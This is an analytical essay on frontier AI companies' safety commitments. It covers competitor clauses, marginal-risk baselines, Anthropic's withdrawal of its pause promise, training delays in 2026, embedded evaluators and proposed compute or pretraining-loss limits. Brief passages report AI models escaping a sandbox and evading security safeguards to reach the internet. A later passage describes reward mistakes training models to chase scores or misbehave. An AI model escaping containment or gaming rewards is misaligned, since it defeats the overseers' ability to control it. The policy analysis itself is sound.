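### The exceptions companies wrote for rivals

Many companies have made their promises less burdensome by adding competitor clauses, which let them relax their safeguards if a rival reaches the same capability without equivalent ones. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The main clauses differ in what a rival must do to trigger them and what the company must then do.

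| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" is advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help in defense | Loosen its restrictions, but only "in consultation with governmental authorities" |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without "equivalent" measures, creating "a serious risk for the world" | "Lower the Required Safeguards", while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
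| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without "comparable" safeguards | Adjust its safeguards if this does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Make its own adoption depend on theirs |
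| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations" | Count the added risk of releasing its own model as "likely low" |

Anthropic's second clause was far broader than its first. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, nor catastrophe imminent. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions when its AI might help prevent a disaster, while version 2 let it do so because its own contribution to the risk "would be small". Version 2 also required Anthropic to lobby the government afterward rather than consult it beforehand. The clause was in a footnote to the rule on changing the policy. As Williams and Freund point out, it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, though many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding.

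OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but it is the only one of the five that requires the company to remain safer than its rival. This requirement is weak if the rival has no safeguards, since even a modest filter would satisfy it. The condition about overall risk would then be the main constraint. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face breach, so the clause may change.

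Google argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Version 3.1 of its safety framework lets it consider rivals' misuse safeguards when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold. For models past an AI R&D threshold, the framework lists only rivals' security as a point of comparison. Google does not promise to announce when a rival's weak safeguards have influenced a decision. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's score for defining risk tolerance after version 3.0 allowed comparisons with rivals.

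Meta's threshold depends on what other models can do. A model reaches the "critical" level only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, each company could say that the attack would have happened with the other's model, and neither model would cross the threshold.

### How small additions can raise total risk

All these clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two ways to measure it. A company can measure the risk its model adds to a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or to a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. Under the second approach, every new model can seem safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

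Suppose existing models cause 100 expected deaths a year, and a rule allows each new model to raise this number by up to 5 percent. If five companies each release four models a year, expected deaths could reach about 265 after one year (100 × 1.05²⁰) and almost 1,900 after three, without any single release breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk.

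Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend expressing the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each model could add at most five deaths, the total after three years would be 400. The total would grow much more slowly, but still without limit. Limiting the combined increase since 2023 would cap it, but a careful company might then have to stop because of risks that its rivals created. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes this choice between handicapping development and allowing "risk creep".

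Some companies have used a fixed baseline and a moving one in the same policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy compared a model's help with weapons to the online resources of 2023, but its competitor clause let the safeguards required after a model crossed the threshold depend on rivals' current models. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise combines a 2021 baseline with a competitor clause.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would prevent a downward spiral if companies could measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose two companies each have safeguards of strength 100 but underestimate the other's by 10 percent. The first estimates its rival's safeguards at 90 and lowers its own to 91. The second then estimates the first's at about 82 and lowers its own to 83. The first now estimates the second's at about 75 and drops to 76, and each company still believes it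 is the safer one.

Such errors are likely. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model. Williams and colleagues add that companies keep some safeguards confidential and seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.

Even if a company is right about its rival's weaker safeguards, it could increase total risk by matching them. Misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's less protected model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely. Harm from bad medical advice also grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent.

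A competitor clause lets the least careful developer bring the standard down, but comparisons with others can also keep standards high. For example, a principle in European transport regulation makes the best current practice the minimum by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

### When the case for carrying on succeeds

Anthropic defends its current approach by arguing that a company that pauses alone may remove little risk and hand the lead to a less careful rival. It argues that the company would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence what happens next. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning and think the collective action problem is real.

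However, a lone pause may remove more risk than it seems to. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 41 percent. If one of them pauses, the total falls to 34 percent, a reduction of about a sixth. If each had a 60 percent chance, one pause would reduce the total only from 99 to 97 percent. On these assumptions, a company can call its contribution to the risk negligible only if the others are almost certain to cause a catastrophe without it. A better argument that a lone pause achieves little is that rivals would take over the company's customers and researchers, which would shift the risk to them.

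Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company carries on, 12 percent if it pauses alone and a less careful rival takes the lead, and 4 percent if its pause persuades everyone to stop. If the others follow with probability r, the risk after a pause is 4r + 12(1 − r) percent, so pausing lowers the risk only if r is above 25 percent. If the rival is so careless that its lead would mean a 20 percent risk, r has to be above about 63 percent. If the rival is equally careful, any chance of persuading the others justifies the pause.

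For the defense to succeed, then, a company's rivals must be both unlikely to follow it and substantially less careful. The company must also use its position to reduce risk by more than its own progress adds, including the risk it adds by pushing rivals to speed up. It is poorly placed to judge impartially whether it meets these conditions. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

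The argument also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. If a rival would create a 30 percent risk, running a 28 percent risk to stay ahead looks like an improvement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Rivals' progress is a much better reason for refusing to pause alone than for weakening safeguards. A filter that blocks a narrow set of questions about weapons hardly slows a company down, so removing it would do little to protect the company's lead. Most competitor clauses do not distinguish between safeguards like this and those that slow a company enough to affect the race.

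A company can also offer, as Anthropic did in June, to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. This avoids the disadvantage of stopping alone, but in the prisoner's dilemma each company would still need a penalty to keep it from breaking the agreement. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards shared by companies.

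## How companies' own commitments have fared

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It had made the promise in 2023 and retained it in four versions of the policy, with widening exceptions. Anthropic feared that one developer would pause while others carried on with weak safeguards. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

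### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No general promise; delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Required levels for two steps beyond current capabilities | Plans for the next step only |
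| Security against state hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Risk reporting | Mainly about individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A public roadmap, which Anthropic can change |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise to match them | A "significant effort" to match them at similar cost |

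Anthropic's old commitments were already conditional, because the competitor clause let it lower its strong safeguards if a rival did without them. Williams and Freund point out that under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker safeguards and adds more only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. Suppose a rival has an equally capable model and keeps its safeguards secret. Anthropic would have kept its own strong safeguards under version 2.2, because it would have had no evidence to justify lowering them. Version 3.0 lets it keep weaker safeguards in the same situation, because it has no evidence that obliges it to add stronger ones.

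Both of the remaining promises to delay concern models that could dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall. Neither situation is likely, because a clear lead is rare in a close race and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model is careless.

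The new reports require more of Anthropic than the old policy did. Anthropic must say how much risk its models pose, whether the benefits justify that risk, and why. The reports must cover any model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it never releases the model. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its models seem to add little to the risk from rivals' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

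Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it promises to "openly grade" its progress toward them. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it is falling short.

### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

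Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also gave a more practical reason. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds that required protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, the research organization whose security levels Anthropic uses, says nobody can currently achieve the highest one.

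Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it began to look burdensome. It may have wanted to escape the burden, or it may have discovered that the promise was impossible to keep. Karnofsky's account somewhat supports the second explanation. He thinks a public goal puts useful pressure on staff when it is ambitious but achievable, as the goal of resisting jailbreaks turned out to be. The later security goals were far from achievable, and he believes they distorted Anthropic's priorities and its risk assessments.

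However, an impossible security standard is a reason to drop the promise only if continuing without it is acceptable. The original policy required a company that could not secure its models in time to stop until it could. Anthropic rejected stopping because of its rivals, so the practical argument for dropping the promise depends on the argument about racing.

### Whether the old promise was binding

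Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy bound it to a mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Habryka had been asking staff about a different promise, not to push AI capabilities forward, which he thought Anthropic had broken. He says they denied having made that promise but told him he should hold the company to its scaling policy.

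According to Semafor, a board member used the same image to defend the new policy, saying it would allow more flexible responses than tying the company to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He denies that a voluntary pause was a core goal when he and METR developed the idea. He had hoped that companies' policies would lead to regulation.

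Version 2.2 of the policy partly supports both sides, because it combined a plain public commitment with the competitor clause in a footnote and a procedure for changing the policy. Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic or campaign for stricter laws could reasonably have relied on the commitment and overlooked the footnote. The company gained from that misunderstanding and was in the best position to correct it.

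Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and thinks that changing the policy quietly just before a release would have been especially bad. Anthropic had done something close to this in May 2025, when it loosened a security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

In an analysis published through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Williams and Freund write that they began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise until it needed to get out of it, and then used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures,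 which is what it did and what they prefer. They were still concerned that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worried about this less than others did, partly because they already thought a pause unlikely, and they think the roadmap and the risk reports help to compensate.

Their argument is a good reason to drop a promise the company would not keep, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic put so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither measure would have made Anthropic stop while its rivals carried on, so the argument about racing is not a strong reason to refuse them. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed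 to meet even the modest commitments it still describes as unilateral.

They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without doing enough to make up for it. OpenAI and Google have not obviously done so. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in September 2026, when it accepted that Astra needed safeguards during development. Google added a lower tier of thresholds in April. It allows itself to take rivals' weak safeguards into account, but it has done so since 2025, before Anthropic's change. OpenAI has promised to revise its framework, and the revision will be a harder test of whether it weakens its commitments.

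### The White House and Seoul commitments

Anthropic is unusual mainly in having announced its retreat. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights and publish reports on what the models can do. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric, using only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

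The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. The study counted only public evidence, so a company with good security could score zero if it said nothing about it. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to describe their defenses in detail. The scores may therefore understate how much the companies did.

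The 2024 Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a framework by a fixed date. By December 2025, ten months after that date, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a full framework. xAI had a draft in time, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is also in tension with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds. Under the new policy, Anthropic can conclude that industry-wide AI risk is high, explain that its own share is small, and continue. The Seoul promise does let signatories choose their own thresholds, but it constrains them very little if they can do so after seeing the risk.

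Reports on individual models have often come late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, in a release it called experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks afterward. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

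In each case the company decided which releases counted. A promise to report on every "significant" or "frontier" model is weak if the company can call a product experimental or ordinary. Still, most of the missing reports eventually appeared, and critics could point to a specific overdue document. It is much harder for them to point to a breach of a promise about how a company uses its resources internally. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and several people familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team had never received that share.

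### Delays in the second half of 2026

Two AI companies have voluntarily slowed down since August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

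In September, Altman also said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. He wrote that pacing is not the same as stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that the company had also postponed some product launches.

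Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying each new model's work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

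### What the delays cost

The six-week delay is the larger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would grow by about 30 percent in those six weeks.

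The actual loss could be smaller, because Anthropic delayed the start of a long process and its researchers could use the extra weeks to plan a better training run. Its current models also remained on sale throughout. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that included alignment. Anthropic says the delay also helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were.

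The 14-day wait slows research less than a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least for now. Suppose a company completes a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 30 percent faster than the last. Using the new model for the full 120 days would produce as much research as 156 days at the old pace. A 14-day wait would lose about 4 of those 156 days, or 3 percent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lose 12 to 17 percent.

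A wait slows progress more as AI contributes more to research. If each new model tripled the pace of research, a 14-day wait would reduce progress by about 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by 33 to 50 percent. This suits a speed limit, since it slows a company most when the feedback from AI research is strongest. A wait also sets a minimum time between model generations if each one has to help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six.

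The limit is looser in practice, because the company can keep using older models to improve its models during the wait. It also decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability. For example, a tool that finds errors in training runs could serve safety and capability research equally well. A company under pressure could classify a lot of useful work as safety research without technically breaking its promise.

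### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model or published a report, but not when it started pretraining or which model its researchers used on a given day. Checking promises about those activities requires someone inside the company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists with ongoing access much like an employee's, who would check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. He called this the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

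Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions.

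*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this arrangement is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them.

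The concern about independence is partly about personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest under the rules for accountants. Anthropic set a similar standard for formal reviews of its risk reports in version 3.0 of its policy. Anyone with a financial interest in the company, or with a family member, partner or housemate there, may not conduct a review or supervise the reviewers.

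METR has so far behaved better than one would expect from this criticism. It publicly faulted the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, and it considered it plausible that the company had crossed its AI R&D threshold by July, although Anthropic said it had not. A captured reviewer would have had little reason to publish either judgment. Reviewers' lack of authority is the more serious problem. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, but it could not overrule the redactions. Similarly, an evaluator who saw a researcher use a new model on day 3 of the 14-day wait could report it but not stop it.

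Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Such pressure can spread a practice that helps a company attract staff without slowing its progress much, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that copies the pause also loses time.

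There is much less evidence that rivals will match the delays themselves. OpenAI's pause followed a security failure and came before Anthropic's, so it can't have been a response to it. In its own essay, published the day Anthropic announced its delay and waiting period, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared standards. These are ideas for what the industry should do together, and agreeing with them does not commit any company to match a rival's delay.

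### Which kinds of promise have lasted

Promises to add safeguards against misuse have lasted best. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections since May 2025 and committed to them again in version 3.0, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI and Google also added protections when their models came close to a threshold. These promises are easy to keep, but the protections can still lapse, as with the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters. Companies did not keep the most demanding security promises, which were to protect against the most capable state hackers.

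Promises to disclose have weakened but survived. Companies have published late, left models out and redacted what matters most, but the amount of published information has grown. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that its earlier reports might have missed, and outsiders have used the risk reports to challenge the company's conclusions. A company that breaks a promise to publish can also repair most of the damage by publishing later, but it has no similar remedy after releasing a model it had promised to hold back.

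Anthropic's general promise to stop lapsed before it was tested. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training, though no such promise required it. This weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral slowdown impossible. It also suggests that incidents, public alarm and leaders' judgment may influence when a company slows down more than the wording of its policy does.

A delay like this is a poor substitute for a commitment, because outsiders cannot predict when it will begin or what has to happen before it ends. Anthropic will start pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress, but it has not published a test for that. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

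## Limits shared by several companies or set by law

A company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. The leading companies can avoid this by all stopping at the same point, but they have to agree on that point and notice when one of them passes it. If a limit uses words like "significantly help", each company can interpret it in its own favor. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret, and it can also serve as a focal point for companies that do not trust each other.

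### Games about a dangerous threshold

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how a threshold's precision affects cooperation. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each player €20, plus €11 to spend on chips for the group. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, a catastrophe cost every member €15 of their €20. Players could propose a target and pledge an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

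The study had four versions of the game. In the first, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the second, they knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the fourth, they knew neither the threshold nor the loss.

When the threshold is known, a player has good reason to contribute. If the other nine have bought 135 chips, a player who buys the last 15 spends €6 and avoids losing €15. An uncertain threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. Including the chip's ordinary payment, the player gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone would gain if everyone contributed,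 but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always reached it, even when they did not know the size of the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, groups still proposed collective targets beforehand, but cooperation collapsed and they missed the targets.

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. With the first study's payoffs, a player personally gains from buying an expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. At that width, the player's expected return is €15 ÷ 16 + €0.05, roughly the chip's €1 cost.

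The threshold in these games was the point at which the catastrophe happened. AI companies can agree on a limit without knowing where that point is, so their limit is closer to the targets that the students proposed and then missed. Picking a number is therefore not enough, but an agreed limit is useful because others can see a breach and punish it, which the students could not do.

The games differ from AI development in other ways. The students played once, for small sums, while companies deal with each other for years and governments can fine them. The students' contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. In AI, one reckless developer might cause a catastrophe even if the others are careful.

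### Training compute

Existing laws mostly set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, this is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws.

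Compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts and the unit is the same at every company. However, it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would work less well as companies turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer when they answer.

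On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above that level, even if nothing limited the pace of its research.

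IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that reliance on the training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Anthropic expects this change to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

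A lower compute threshold would cover more of today's models but would soon go out of date. If training efficiency triples every year, then in about 2.1 years a company could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

Companies can also move compute from the training run to experiments or to producing artificial training data. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports limiting a company's total research compute instead of the compute used in each run. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman calls compute caps his favorite way to slow development. Unlike a limit on finished models, they also slow the discovery of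 better algorithms.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, since e^0.69 ≈ 2.

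On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

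Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The proposal is an if-then commitment triggered by a number, but he did not set the number or the milestone.

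The measure sums up general ability in one figure, does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and is available to developers before reinforcement learning begins. It might also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike if their pretraining loss was the same, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a particular value. This is decent support for Pachocki, but the models were small and had only been pretrained.

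A limit of this kind could take effect soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the models OpenAI had disclosed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. At the old pace, it would reach 0.70 in about one and a half years and 0.68 in about two and a half years.

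OpenAI measured all this on a fixed sample of its own code. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits the sample is small.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first model's company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model appears to have entered Pachocki's window.

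Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are probably right that it is easy, since companies could measure loss per character on the same text. Until they do, Anthropic's 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra are not comparable.

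### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on it. The table shows some of his evidence, as 机器之心 reports it. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
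| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points because o3 had far more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a higher loss does not reliably rule that out.

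His second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse by changing how they finish pretraining, or by training the model for something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies would lose almost nothing by doing this if the finished product worked just as well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but it is less clear whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, for example, would count as cheating.

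Third, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in one task's reward can train a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits, misalignment scores fell as the underlying model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

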